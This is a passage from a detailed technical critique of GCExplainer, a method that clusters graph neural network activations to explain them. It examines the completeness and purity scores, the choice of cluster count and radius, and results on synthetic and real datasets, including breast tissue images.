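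Kipf and Welling's formula can also give different nodes identical activations, because it doesn't treat a node's own vector differently from those of its neighbours. In carbon monoxide, for example, both atoms get half the carbon vector plus half the oxygen vector, so their activations are identical from then on. Geerts and colleagues show that a separate, learned weight for the node's own vector removes this kind of limitation.

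Graph attention networks (GATs) replace the fixed weights with learned ones, so some neighbours count more than others. The weights at each node add up to one, so the result is a weighted average. If all the vectors are identical, the weights make no difference. *Improving Attention Mechanism in Graph Neural Networks via Cardinality Preservation* (2019) points out that even when nodes have features, this kind of attention loses the number of neighbours and keeps only their distribution. The paper proposes building the number back into the layer.

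Magister and Liò ran into this problem in April 2026, when they compared their concept-based layer with a GCN and a GAT. On BA-Shapes the GCN averaged 96.86% over five training runs. The GAT scored 47.14% in every run, and predicting the labels from its clusters also gave 47.14%. A network that always answered "base" would get the same score on a test set of 140 nodes, a fifth of the graph, if 66 of them were base nodes. The GAT also scored exactly 50% on a task with two classes of graph and 33.33% on one with three.

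Magister and Liò suggest that the identical starting features hampered the GAT's learning. The theory supports the stronger conclusion that no amount of training could have helped. Their other results fit this conclusion. The GAT reached 98.20% on House-Colour, where nodes have colours as features, and their own layer, which mixes attention with the GCN's weights, reached 98.86% on BA-Shapes.

Someone using the clustering method could easily miss this failure. If all 700 activations are the same, every node is at distance zero from the centroid, but the program will still draw five of them, chosen arbitrarily. Checking the network's accuracy first, or counting the distinct activations, would reveal the problem.

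### The argument from human perception

Magister and colleagues justify the method with the evidence behind ACE rather than with computation trees. That evidence links distances between activations in image networks to human judgements of similarity. If the link also held for graphs, nodes in the same cluster would tend to look alike to a person.

The theory gives reasons to doubt this. People easily see whether a ring is closed and how many nodes it has, but nodes in the ring of six and the triangle have identical activations in any standard GNN. Conversely, a person may dismiss a stray link that changes a computation tree more than the difference between a top and a bottom node does. Two linked nodes may also have similar activations despite having different roles, because they receive many of the same messages.

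The perceptual argument helps explain why some clusters are easy to name. In BA-Shapes, nodes with the same role have similar trees, the same label and similar drawings, so we can't tell which of these similarities is responsible. A better test would use graphs where nodes can be alike in one of these ways but not the others, and have people pick the odd one out among six neighbourhood drawings, as Ghorbani and colleagues did with image segments.

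## What do the scores measure, and how are k and n chosen?

Magister and colleagues offer two scores to help choose the number of clusters, $k$, and the number of steps to draw around each node, $n$. Completeness measures how well a node's cluster predicts its label, and purity measures how much the drawings within a cluster differ. Completeness depends only on $k$, while purity depends on both $k$ and $n$.

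### Completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) introduced completeness in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. They were concerned that methods such as ACE can find concepts that each matter to a prediction but together don't account for it. In their example, the label depends on whether an odd number of features is present, and each feature is present half the time. Someone who knows all the features but one can still only guess. They therefore score the whole set of concepts at once:

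$$\text{completeness}=\frac{A_{\text{concepts}}-A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{model}}-A_{\text{chance}}}$$

$A_{\text{concepts}}$ is the best accuracy achievable from the concepts alone, $A_{\text{chance}}$ is the accuracy of guessing, and $A_{\text{model}}$ is the accuracy of the model. To find $A_{\text{concepts}}$, Yeh and colleagues train a small network to turn concept scores back into activations, then run these through the model's remaining layers. A score of 0 means that predicting labels from the concepts is no more accurate than guessing, and 1 means it is as accurate as the model.

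GCExplainer uses a simpler version, $A_{\text{concepts}}$ without the rescaling. It replaces the model's remaining layers with a decision tree, a classifier that works through a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree's only input is the node's cluster number. Magister and colleagues train the tree on the training nodes and report its accuracy on the test nodes.

With so little input, we can work out what the tree will do. It can't tell two nodes in the same cluster apart, so it has to give them the same label. If cluster $j$ contains $n_{jy}$ nodes with the true label $y$, choosing $y$ for that cluster gets $n_{jy}$ nodes right, and the best choice is the most common label. For $N$ nodes in total, the best possible score is therefore

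$$\text{completeness}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max_y\, n_{jy}$$

The tree splits the nodes on thresholds, such as whether the cluster number is below 4.5. With enough splits it can isolate any cluster, so it doesn't matter that the clusters are numbered arbitrarily. The published scores can be slightly lower than this formula gives because the tree learns each cluster's majority label from the training nodes, and the majority label among the test nodes may be different.

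*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proves a formula for the simplest case, with one yes-or-no concept $c$ and a model $h$ that predicts either $+1$ or $-1$:

$$\frac12+\frac12\sum_{\ell=\pm1}\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[h\mid c=\ell]\,\bigr|\cdot\Pr(c=\ell)$$

If the model predicts $+1$ for a share $p$ of one group, the group's average prediction is $2p-1$ and its accuracy is $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is larger. This is the same majority rule, applied to the model's predictions instead of the true labels.

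Suppose the clusters separate the 300 base nodes, 80 tops, 160 middles and 160 bottoms of BA-Shapes perfectly, except that middle and bottom nodes share one. Whichever label the tree picks for that cluster, it gets 160 of the 320 nodes wrong, and the score is $(300+80+160)/700=77.1\%$. Other mistakes cost more or less:

| Clusters | Nodes right | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| One label per cluster | 700 | 100% |
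| Tops and bottoms share a cluster | 620 | 88.6% |
| Middles and bottoms share a cluster | 540 | 77.1% |
| All nodes in one cluster | 300 | 42.9% |

The lowest possible score here is 43%, so a completeness of 80% is less impressive than it sounds. Small classes also have little effect on the score. Missing every house top lowers it by only 11 points, although "top of a house" is as much a concept as the others.

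By the formula, splitting a cluster in two can never lower completeness, because both halves can keep the old label. With one node per cluster, completeness is 100%, but the clusters explain nothing. Completeness can therefore show that $k$ is too small, but it's a poor guide to whether $k$ is too large.

When nodes have features, Jürß, Magister and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody Needs a Little HELP*, recommend also computing the score from the features alone, without link information, as another baseline. They tried this on BBBP, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cross the blood-brain barrier, and predicted each molecule's label from all of its nodes together. GCExplainer's clusters scored 86.0% and the features alone scored 79.4%, so a high score on BBBP is weak evidence that the clusters captured any structure. The gap was wider on Mutagenicity, where the clusters scored 77.5%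 and the features alone scored 62.1%.

### True labels and the network's own answers

GCExplainer's completeness score compares the tree's predictions with the true labels, so it doesn't measure fidelity, which is how often an explanation reproduces the network's own output, including its mistakes. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) points out that completeness describes only the dataset if we calculate it without the model and predict the true labels. GCExplainer's score depends on the network only through the clusters, since the labels come from the dataset.

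The difference matters when the network is wrong. Suppose a network classifies all of BA-Shapes correctly except for 20 top nodes, which it classifies as bottom nodes, and k-means puts those 20 in a cluster of their own. Their true label is "top", so the tree predicts "top" for that cluster, even though the network it is supposed to help explain predicts "bottom". Completeness is 100%, while the network's accuracy is 680/700, or 97.1%.

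This can happen when the clusters follow the network's decisions closely. If the network gives every node within a cluster the same label, completeness is at least as high as the network's accuracy on the same nodes, because the majority rule picks the most accurate label for each cluster.

*Subgraph Concept Networks* instead treats model accuracy as an upper bound on completeness, and cites the GCExplainer paper for this. But the results in that paper contradict the claim, because completeness is higher than accuracy on four of its seven datasets. On BA-Shapes, completeness is 0.964 and accuracy is 0.956, which is consistent with 132 and 131 correct out of 137 test nodes, a difference of one node. The gap is larger on Reddit-Binary, the dataset of discussion threads, where completeness is 0.967 and accuracy is 0.899.

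Part of the Reddit-Binary gap may arise because completeness averages over nodes, while accuracy counts each thread once. For graph classification, the tree predicts the label of the whole thread from one node. With one thread of 900 users and another of 100, a classifier that gets only the larger one right scores 90% by nodes and 50% by threads. If large threads are easier to classify, completeness will be higher than accuracy. This explanation is a guess. Later networks did not score as high on Reddit-Binary. *Subgraph Concept Networks* reports the same kind of node-level score for several networks with built-in clusters, with results from 61% to 70%.

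For node classification, a completeness well below the network's accuracy means that some clusters mix nodes to which the network gives different labels, so the clusters have lost information that the network uses. A completeness equal to the accuracy is harder to interpret, because the tree and the network could classify different nodes correctly. Checking this requires comparing their predictions node by node.

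### Purity

Magister and colleagues call a cluster pure if its drawings all show the same graph. They measure departures from this by graph edit distance, the cheapest way to turn one graph into another:

$$\mathrm{GED}(g_1,g_2)=\min_{(e_1,\dots,e_m)}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}c(e_i)$$

The minimum is over all series of edits $e_1,\dots,e_m$ that turn $g_1$ into $g_2$. An edit adds or removes a node or a link, and $c(e_i)$ is its cost. If every edit costs 1, the distance is the smallest number of edits. For example, a house is 2 edits away from a house with one extra node attached, because we add a node and a link. It is 1 edit away from a house with an extra link between two of its nodes. Despite the name, lower purity scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

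Computing this distance is slow because the program has to consider different ways of matching one graph's nodes to the other's. Two graphs of 15 nodes have about 1.3 trillion complete matchings. To save time, Magister and colleagues compare only the three examples nearest each centroid and skip drawings with more than 15 nodes. With ten clusters on BA-Shapes, the score is based on at most 30 of the 700 nodes.

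The size limit affects houses too. When a middle node links to a base node, its drawing with $n=2$ contains the five nodes of the house, the base node and all the base node's other neighbours. The drawing has 11 nodes if the base node has six links in total, and 14 if it has nine. These two drawings are at least 6 edits apart, even though the highlighted nodes have the same role. If the base node has eleven links, the drawing has 16 nodes and the program skips it. For such middle nodes, purity mostly measures how many links the base node has.

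Jürß and colleagues raise further objections based on chemistry. Two groups of atoms that differ by a single edit can have very different effects. Purity also ignores which element each atom is, so an NO₂ group and a chain of three carbon atoms count as identical. Finally, purity assumes that each concept has only one shape, but it may be reasonable for a network to treat carbon chains of different lengths alike. A cluster that mixes the lengths would then describe the network correctly but still get a bad score.

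### Choosing k and n on BA-Shapes

Magister and colleagues tried three values of each setting on BA-Shapes:

| $k$ | Completeness | Purity, $n=1$ | Purity, $n=2$ | Purity, $n=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.810 | 8.375 | 1.000 | 6.000 |
| 10 | 0.964 | 3.500 | 3.375 | 5.500 |
| 15 | 0.956 | 3.455 | 2.417 | 0.000 |

Magister and colleagues settled on $k=10$ and $n=2$. Completeness supports ruling out five clusters, since going from 5 clusters to 10 adds 21 correct answers on a test set of 137 nodes. Going from 10 to 15 loses one, which is too small a difference to choose between them. They chose 10 because they saw the same concepts repeated in the drawings when $k$ was above 10.

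If the right $k$ is unclear, it is probably safer to set it slightly too high. Jürß and colleagues found that their network, which also uses k-means, wasn't very sensitive to $k$ as long as they overestimated it a little. Extra clusters tend to split a concept into finer versions, such as houses with one neighbour and houses with two. A reader can merge two clusters that look alike more easily than separate two patterns that share a cluster.

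The purity scores are harder to reconcile with the choice. Magister and colleagues conclude that $n=2$ is best across the values of $k$ and that purity is generally worse with 5 clusters than with 15, but the table only partly supports these conclusions. With 15 clusters, the best score is at $n=3$. At $n=2$, their preferred radius, $k=5$ scores best, although it has the lowest completeness. Magister and colleagues attribute poor purity at low $k$ to different concepts ending up in one cluster. But a cluster that contains several concepts doesn't necessarily have poor purity, because the three nodes nearest its centroid can all show the same one.

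The perfect 0.000 at $k=15$ and $n=3$ is especially odd because Magister and colleagues say that, with ten clusters, the concept is harder to identify at $n=3$, where the drawings fill up with base nodes. The likely explanation is the size limit. *Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks* describes a cluster's purity as based on the distances from the top example to the next two. These distances are whole numbers, so their average is a whole or half number. With at most 15 such scores, the overall average of 3.455 at $n=1$ can only come from 11 scores adding up to 38, so four of the 15 clusters seem to be missing. By the same reasoning, the 2.417 at $n=2$ comes from either 6 or 12 clusters.

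At $n=3$ the drawings are larger still, so even fewer clusters should qualify. A cluster could still qualify if it consists of bottom nodes on the far side of the house from the link to the base graph. The base node is exactly three steps from these nodes, so without random links each drawing shows the house plus one node. All the drawings are then identical, and a few such clusters would be enough to produce a score of 0.000. This is an inference from the published averages, but it fits both the perfect score and the crowded drawings.

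If it is right, the cells of the table are based on different selections of clusters, and we can learn little about $k$ or $n$ by comparing them. Magister and colleagues acknowledge the general problem when they compare clustering algorithms. They warn that the averages cover different numbers of samples, and they give completeness more weight than purity.

### Why a person makes the final choice

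On Reddit-Binary, Magister and colleagues disagreed with their own scores. Completeness barely changed between settings, so they chose the smallest $k$, 20, to avoid redundant clusters. Purity came out as follows:

| $k$ | $n=1$ | $n=2$ | $n=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.056 | 9.000 | 6.000 |
| 30 | 2.056 | 3.115 | 6.000 |
| 40 | 2.056 | 4.500 | 6.000 |

Magister and colleagues concluded that $k=20$ and $n=2$ was arguably the best setting, even though the scores clearly favour $n=1$ and this setting's purity of 9.000 is the worst in the table. They found that the drawings at $n=1$ showed too little of the thread, with structures so simple that different clusters looked the same. At $n=2$ they could tell users reacting to a topic from experts answering questions, which is the distinction the network has to learn.

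Purity favours small drawings because they have fewer parts that can differ. At $n=0$ every drawing would be a single node and every cluster would be perfectly pure, but nobody could learn anything from the drawings. Neither score measures whether a drawing is informative, so a user who relied on the scores alone could end up choosing many clusters and tiny drawings.

The purity scores at $n=1$ and $n=3$ are exactly the same for 20, 30 and 40 clusters, much as the completeness scores were. A different $k$ should change which nodes are nearest the centroids, so the table is only weak evidence that $k$ makes no difference on this dataset.

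Mainly because of these results, Magister and colleagues leave the final choice to a person, who may also know things about the data that no score reflects. They consider $n$ the more important choice because it determines how complex the drawings are.

They chose $n=2$ for BA-Shapes to fit the house they already knew was there, which shows how much this knowledge matters. The choice of $n$ can't have caused the tops of houses to be grouped together, but it ensured that the pictures would show a complete house and not much else. For an unfamiliar graph, the best substitute for this knowledge is to draw the same clusters at several radii, up to the number of message-passing layers, and check whether the interpretation changes.

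A good $k$ for one network may also be wrong for another. In *Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks*, Magister and colleagues compared GCExplainer with their new network and reused the values of $k$ from 2021, even though they had trained new networks for GCExplainer to explain. The one for BA-Shapes had four layers of 10 units instead of three layers of 20. GCExplainer might have done somewhat better if $k$ had been chosen again for these networks.

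### What became of purity

Magister and colleagues made purity more lenient in the same 2022 paper. They reported only the score of the purest cluster for each network, and they lowered the size limit to between 10 and 13 nodes, depending on the dataset. The purest cluster can score much better than the average. In the 2021 results for BA-Shapes with ten clusters, the purest cluster scores 0.000, the average is 3.375 and the worst cluster scores 10.000. A near-perfect score in the 2022 paper therefore means only that at least one cluster had matching examples.

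Jürß and colleagues replaced purity with a measure they call conformity, which doesn't need edit distances. They group a cluster's identical subgraphs together, and count a group as noise if it makes up less than 10% of the cluster. Conformity is the share of subgraphs that aren't noise. If a cluster contains 60 plain houses, 25 houses with the same extra link and 15 subgraphs that each occur once, its conformity is 85%. Unlike purity, conformity takes atom types into account, allows a concept to have several shapes, and is calculated from the whole cluster instead of three examples.

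On Mutagenicity, GCExplainer's clusters had a conformity of only 16.5%. HELP, the network that Jürß and colleagues propose, scored 83.6%, with slightly lower completeness. At least some of the gap arises because HELP merges connected nodes from the same cluster, so its conformity can be calculated on the merged part alone, while GCExplainer's is calculated on whole neighbourhoods, which vary more. Still, the low score suggests that most neighbourhoods in a typical GCExplainer cluster of atoms are rare variants, too many to show in five drawings.

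Conformity also relies on an arbitrary 10% threshold, and checking which subgraphs are identical was too slow for Reddit-Binary. In April 2026, Magister and colleagues left purity out of *Subgraph Concept Networks* because the subgraphs had become too large to compute edit distances between them. They kept completeness and added scores for how consistently the network assigns nodes to subgraphs, but none of these scores measures whether the drawings within a cluster look alike.

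## What did the method find on planted and on real structures?

Magister and colleagues tested GCExplainer on seven datasets that researchers had already used to evaluate GNNExplainer. Five are artificial graphs with planted motifs, and the other two are real.

### The datasets and the scores

Besides BA-Shapes, there are four artificial graphs:

- BA-Community joins two BA-Shapes graphs. The network has to name a node's community as well as its role, which makes eight classes. Each node has a feature that identifies its community.
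- BA-Grid consists of a Barabási–Albert graph and 80 grids of 3 by 3 nodes.
- Tree-Cycles consists of a binary tree of depth eight and 80 rings of six nodes.
- Tree-Grid consists of the same kind of tree and 80 grids of 3 by 3 nodes.

In the last three, the only classes are "motif" and "base", so guessing scores fairly well. In Tree-Grid, the base tree has 511 nodes and the grid motifs have 720, so a network that always predicted "motif" would be right 58% of the time.

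The real datasets are Mutagenicity and Reddit-Binary. Mutagenicity contains molecules, some of which cause mutations in a bacterium. Reddit-Binary contains discussion threads, with users as nodes and their interactions as links. Ying and colleagues had suggested expecting carbon rings and the NO₂ group in mutagenic molecules, and star shapes in the threads, where many users react to one topic or one expert answers many questions.

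Magister and colleagues trained one GCN per dataset on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. They aimed for at least 95% accuracy on nodes and 85% on whole graphs.

| Dataset | Message-passing layers | $k$ | Completeness | Average purity (0 is best) | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 3 | 10 | 0.964 | 3.375 | 0.956 |
| BA-Community | 6 | 30 | 0.678 | 4.923 | 0.990 or 0.952 |
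| BA-Grid | 3 | 10 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.952 or 0.990 |
| Tree-Cycles | 3 | 10 | 0.949 | 1.167 | 0.955 |
| Tree-Grid | 7 | 10 | 0.965 | 3.100 | 0.957 |
| Mutagenicity | 4 | 30 | 0.713 | 6.968 | 0.869 |
| Reddit-Binary | 4 | 30 | 0.967 | 5.400 | 0.899 |

The test accuracies for BA-Community and BA-Grid are uncertain because two tables in the paper disagree. The main results table gives 0.990 for BA-Community and 0.952 for BA-Grid, while a table in the appendix swaps the two. The appendix is probably right, because its test accuracies are close to the training accuracies it lists, 95.7% for BA-Community and 99.0% for BA-Grid. Almost all the completeness scores for BA-Grid also fit a test set of 205 nodes. On 205 nodes, 203 correct answers give 0.990, but no number of correct answers gives 0.952.

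The abstract has a similar problem. It gives an average completeness of 0.753, but the seven scores in the table average 0.891.

### Houses, grids and rings

On BA-Shapes, the drawings show the planted house, and different clusters highlight different positions in it. One cluster contains bottom nodes. Another contains top nodes, and its drawings include the link to the base graph. Two more separate the near side of a house from the far side.

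The labels are the same for the near and far sides, so the clusters are finer than the task requires. With ten clusters for four classes, k-means had to split at least one class. It could have done so in ways that nobody could describe, but its split follows a difference that a person can see. Magister and colleagues conclude that the network differentiates between the two sides. Its activations do differ, but message passing produces that difference almost automatically, so the clusters don't show that the network needs it.

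Magister and colleagues got the same result in 2022 when they trained five new networks per dataset and reran GCExplainer. Their own network with built-in clusters also found the near and far sides. It produced a rule that labels a node "middle" if it belongs to either the near-middle or the far-middle cluster.

The 2022 comparison also found a small cluster that GCExplainer missed. It appeared in the network with built-in clusters and contained houses whose top node links to the base graph. Only the random edges create these links. If those edges fall evenly over the graph, about seven of them join a top node to the base graph. K-means with ten clusters is unlikely to give seven nodes their own cluster unless their activations are far from all the others.

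The clusters also showed the grids and rings clearly. Magister and colleagues (2021) show four clusters for Tree-Cycles, of which three contain ring nodes and one contains tree nodes. They drew the neighbourhoods at a radius of 3, just enough to show a whole ring of six from any of its nodes. In Tree-Grid, four of the five clusters shown contain grid nodes, with separate clusters for middles and corners.

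BA-Grid has perfect scores, but its drawings are less tidy. Magister and colleagues note that a corner node and the middle node of a grid fall into the same cluster. This doesn't lower the completeness score, because both nodes have the label "grid". The researchers also describe two clusters as convoluted because of random links, which is hard to reconcile with a perfect average purity of 0.000 unless the score's size limit excluded these clusters.

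### Why BA-Community scored badly

BA-Community contains the same houses as BA-Shapes, but its completeness is only 0.678. The clusters mostly keep the two communities apart, but one cluster mixes top and bottom nodes. Clusters that separated the communities perfectly and distinguished house nodes from base nodes, but ignored the roles within the house, would score almost as well. The best guess for a house node would then be "middle" or "bottom", and completeness would be $(300+160)/700=65.7\%$.

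Magister and colleagues blame the two base graphs, arguing that the graphs' 600 nodes form only two classes and dominate the clusters, while the houses are spread over six classes. This explanation is weak, because the houses have more nodes (800), and the proportions are the same in BA-Shapes, where ten clusters were enough for a completeness of 0.964. Base nodes may well take up many of the 30 clusters because they vary widely in their number of links, but they vary in BA-Shapes too.

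In their appendix, Magister and colleagues suggest that the network may be at fault because it doesn't separate the nodes clearly in its activations. But even by the lower of the two reported figures, the network labels 95.2% of the test nodes correctly, while the clusters predict the wrong label for 32%. The network's last step therefore finds most of the distinctions that the clusters lose.

The two can differ because the last step is a linear layer, which can give a large weight to a small but consistent difference between tops and bottoms. K-means does not add such weights, so if other differences are larger, such as those caused by the community feature, they determine the clusters. This would explain why the clusters separate communities better than roles, though nobody has tested it on this network.

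Classification errors are a better explanation for the lack of clean clusters in some later networks. The GCN that Magister and Liò trained on BA-Community in 2026 had built-in clusters with a completeness of 61.0%, but it averaged only 70.6% accuracy over five runs, so its clusters couldn't be expected to be clean.

Magister and colleagues also wonder whether the method does poorly on graphs with node features, since BA-Community is the only artificial graph that has them, but one dataset can't settle this. In the 2026 experiments, the GCN's clusters reached 97.8% completeness on House-Colour, where the features are essential, although those clusters came from a step inside the network rather than from k-means.

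### Molecules and discussion threads

On Mutagenicity, the drawings are harder to interpret. One cluster shows rings from molecules of both classes. A second shows rings from only one class, and a third shows rings from only the other. The NO₂ group appears in only one drawing, from a fourth cluster, where Magister and colleagues circled it in red.

They suggest that the result is untidy because the network is less accurate than the ones for the artificial graphs, which may make its clusters less distinct, and because 30 clusters may be too few. But ring clusters with both labels may not be a failure. Rings are common in all kinds of molecules, so a network that detects them would group rings from mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules together.

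The missing NO₂ group is a more serious problem, because chemists associate it with mutagenicity. Whether the method finds it may depend on the network. In 2022, Magister and colleagues recovered both the ring and the NO₂ group with their built-in clusters, and reported that GCExplainer identified similar motifs. They said they lacked the expertise to judge whether the rarer patterns in the real datasets made sense.

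Completeness on this dataset has stayed low. In *Subgraph Concept Networks*, Magister and colleagues report 72.8% for their 2026 network and 74.5% for a competitor, even though both scores use clusters of whole molecules. A low score for clusters of single atoms doesn't prove that important concepts are missing. A carbon atom with two hydrogens occurs in both kinds of molecule, so no clustering could predict the label from it.

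Reddit-Binary has the opposite problem: completeness is high but the pictures are ambiguous. Magister and colleagues show four clusters. They interpret three as experts answering questions, with the expert highlighted in one and the people asking in the other two, and the fourth as users reacting to a topic. They admit that the fourth looks very similar to one of the question clusters and that they tell the two apart by the class label printed above the drawings. The activations must differ, because k-means separated the nodes, but the pictures don't show how. The names "expert" and "reaction" come partly from the labels, so the drawings are not independent evidence that the network recognises either.

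### GNNExplainer on the same nodes

Magister and colleagues also ran GNNExplainer on individual nodes and compared its output with their drawings.

| Node | GCExplainer | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|
| Top of a house, BA-Shapes | house and its link to the base graph | middle nodes of the house and part of the base graph |
| Middle of a house, BA-Community | house and its link to a base graph | base graph, without the house |
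| Grid node, BA-Grid | whole grid | part of the grid |
| Ring node, Tree-Cycles | whole ring and its link to the tree | half the ring and the link |
| Grid node, Tree-Grid | whole grid | one corner of the grid and more of the tree |

Magister and colleagues conclude that GCExplainer's explanations are more intuitive, because it shows the whole motif and several examples of it. This was their own judgement, as they did not ask any users to compare the explanations, even though they presented the method at a 2021 workshop on human-in-the-loop learning. Ghorbani and colleagues had asked users to make such comparisons with image segments.

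The design of the comparison also favours GCExplainer. Because Magister and colleagues chose the display radius to fit the motif, the drawings of house nodes would show whole houses even if the network were untrained. GNNExplainer has to select the links that matter for the prediction, so it can leave out part of the motif. The evidence for GCExplainer is that the nodes in a cluster occupy the same position in their houses, not that the houses are complete.

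On Tree-Cycles, half a ring may even be closer than a whole ring to what the network computes. Message passing cannot establish that a ring is closed, but the network can label most nodes correctly by counting their links. Apart from the root, every node of the original tree has three neighbours or one, while five of the six nodes in a ring have two, unless a random link adds another. A drawing of the complete ring matches what the researchers planted, but could mislead a reader about how the network finds it.

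Magister and colleagues acknowledge part of this, writing that GNNExplainer's result for the ring node is more closely tied to the network's computation and that its arrows show which nodes influence which. They still prefer the clusters because these distinguish positions within a ring and apply to many nodes at once. They didn't test either method for fidelity here, so the comparison can't establish which explanation better reproduces the network's behaviour.

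### Breast tissue

Few published studies apply the full method to practical problems. The clearest example is *Digital Histopathology with Graph Neural Networks* (Farace di Villaforesta, Magister and colleagues, 2023), which shares two authors with the original paper. It uses GCExplainer to explain a network that classifies microscope images of breast tissue.

The data are 400 stained images, 100 each of normal tissue, benign changes, cancer that has not spread into the surrounding tissue, and invasive cancer. A separate program finds the cell nuclei in each image and classifies the cells. Each cell becomes a node, linked to its nearest neighbours, with features that describe the cell's type, texture and appearance. A GCN then predicts the class of the whole image. It classified 80.7% of the test images correctly with all four classes, and 89.7% with only two classes, cancer and no cancer.

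The researchers clustered the cells' activations with k-means and recorded how common each cluster was in each image. They then trained a second classifier, a Logic Explained Network, on these records to produce rules. With 128 clusters, the rule they report for one image of invasive cancer is "invasive if clusters 8 and 79 are strongly present". The image also contained cells from 17 other clusters, some of them more common, but the second classifier had dropped these as less important.

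To interpret the two clusters, Farace di Villaforesta and colleagues drew cells near each centroid and their neighbours up to three steps away, then mapped the drawings back onto the tissue. They judged that the central cells of cluster 8 were probably dividing. The central cells of cluster 79 had unusually complex nuclei. Both are medically plausible, since cancer cells often divide rapidly and have abnormal nuclei.

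Both descriptions also concern the central cell rather than its surroundings. The network receives each cell's appearance as input, so clustering the input features might have produced similar groups without any message passing. The study doesn't include Jürß and colleagues' baseline, which predicts the label from the features alone and would help to test this.

Completeness here is the accuracy of the second classifier, which uses the clusters of the whole image. The table shows how completeness changed with $k$ at the setting that gave the highest score.

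| $k$ | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness (%) | 71.0 | 74.5 | 78.3 | 78.6 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 73.4 |

The best score is slightly higher than the GCN's own accuracy, but with 78 test images the difference amounts to about one image. As the number of clusters, $k$, rose from 4 to 512, the rules became longer and the clusters less well separated, with the silhouette score, a standard measure of separation, falling from 0.355 to 0.191. Someone would also have to interpret up to 256 sets of drawings. Farace di Villaforesta and colleagues leave naming the clusters to medical experts in future work, so their study doesn't show whether a pathologist would agree with their two descriptions or find them useful.

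### Related uses since 2024

Later studies often cluster a GNN's activations, but most use the clusters for something other than GCExplainer's drawings. Jimenez, Hebert-Stevens and colleagues (2024), in *Unravelling the Topographical Organization of Brain Lesions in Variants of Alzheimer's Disease*, built graphs from the protein deposits in brain tissue from 18 patients, 12 with classic Alzheimer's and six with a rapid form. They clustered the activations of the last message-passing layer and used properties of the clusters, such as size and density, to predict the form of the disease. For one type of deposit, accuracy was 99%, compared with 87% for clusters based on the links alone. However, the network had already learned to separate the same two groups of patients, so the clusters may have contained some information about the form of the disease from the start.

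Another tissue study, *Unsupervised and supervised discovery of tissue cellular neighborhoods from cell phenotypes*, ran an existing program called SPACE-GM on breast cancer images. The program computes vectors for small subgraphs of cells, and k-means clusters these vectors to divide the tissue into regions. The study uses the clusters to map the tissue, not to explain the network.

*Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2025) applies k-means with ten clusters to networks that represent air transport planning problems as graphs, with variables and constraints as nodes. It presents the clusters as coloured points in two-dimensional plots, which can show that groups exist but not what the nodes in a group have in common.

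*Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks* (2024) is the closest successor in method, and concerns graphs whose links can join more than two nodes. Like GCExplainer, it runs k-means and picks the node nearest each centroid. Instead of drawing everything within $n$ steps of that node, it draws only the part of the neighbourhood that a local explanation method selects, which removes much of the clutter in GCExplainer's drawings.

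## Would another way of dividing the hidden space show something else?

K-means splits any set of vectors into $k$ groups, even if the vectors are evenly spread. Some of the patterns in the drawings may therefore come from the algorithm rather than the network. Magister and colleagues tested this in the appendix to the GCExplainer paper by trying other clustering algorithms on the same networks.

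### Three algorithms on the same activations

Hierarchical clustering starts with each node in its own cluster and merges two clusters at a time until the user stops it. Magister and colleagues used Ward's method, which always chooses the merger that adds least to the sum of squared distances within clusters. DBSCAN finds dense regions by joining nodes that have enough others within a set distance, and it leaves out isolated nodes.

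They ran both of these and k-means on the raw activations and on versions compressed with PCA, t-SNE and UMAP. PCA keeps the directions in which the nodes vary most. t-SNE and UMAP place the nodes in a few dimensions, usually two, so that close neighbours stay close. The table gives the results for BA-Shapes. The second column shows how many of the eight house roles on their checklist they recognised in the k-means drawings at the best layer. The other columns give completeness at the last message-passing layer.

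| Activations | Roles found, k-means | Completeness, k-means | Completeness, hierarchical | Completeness, DBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 5 | 0.964 | 0.810 | 0.920 |
| PCA | 4 | 0.869 | 0.949 | 0.898 |
| t-SNE | 6 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.934 |
| UMAP | 6 | 0.934 | 0.934 | 0.949 |

Hierarchical clustering and DBSCAN found none of the eight roles in any setting. Magister and colleagues explain that these algorithms grouped together nodes from the same house, while k-means grouped together nodes with the same role in different houses.

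The checklist partly explains why only five of the eight roles were counted. Three of its roles require a house with no link to the base graph, but every house in BA-Shapes has such a link. At the display radius of 2 used here, the link is out of view only for the bottom node on the far side. That leaves the five positions in an attached house, so the highest possible count may be close to five or six.

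Completeness for k-means on the raw activations rises with depth, from 0.612 after the first message-passing layer to 0.752 after the second and 0.964 after the third, and stays at 0.964 after the final linear layer. This supports GCExplainer's use of the last message-passing layer. The role counts support it less, because k-means after t-SNE found five roles at each of the first three layers listed. The counts also cover five layers, but the network has only four, so we can't match them to the completeness scores layer by layer.

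### How a clustering can score well and show no roles

The number of clusters is a likelier reason for k-means' success than the one Magister and colleagues give, which is that k-means minimises the variance within clusters. Ward's method also aims to minimise that variance, and it produces the same two clusters as k-means on the six-node example from earlier. K-means had ten clusters on these datasets, while the researchers chose the number for hierarchical clustering separately at each layer, from a diagram of the mergers.

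The paper doesn't list the numbers of clusters, but the purity scores can give a minimum. If each cluster's score is a whole or half number, the average of 5.913 for hierarchical clustering on the first layer of Tree-Cycles requires at least 23 clusters. Finer clusters can reflect features shared by the nodes of one house, such as a link to the same highly connected base node. They also tend to raise completeness.

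Across three artificial datasets, hierarchical clustering matched or beat k-means on completeness in 42 of 52 combinations of layer and compression:

| Dataset | Hierarchical higher | Equal | K-means higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| BA-Grid | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Tree-Cycles | 13 | 3 | 0 |

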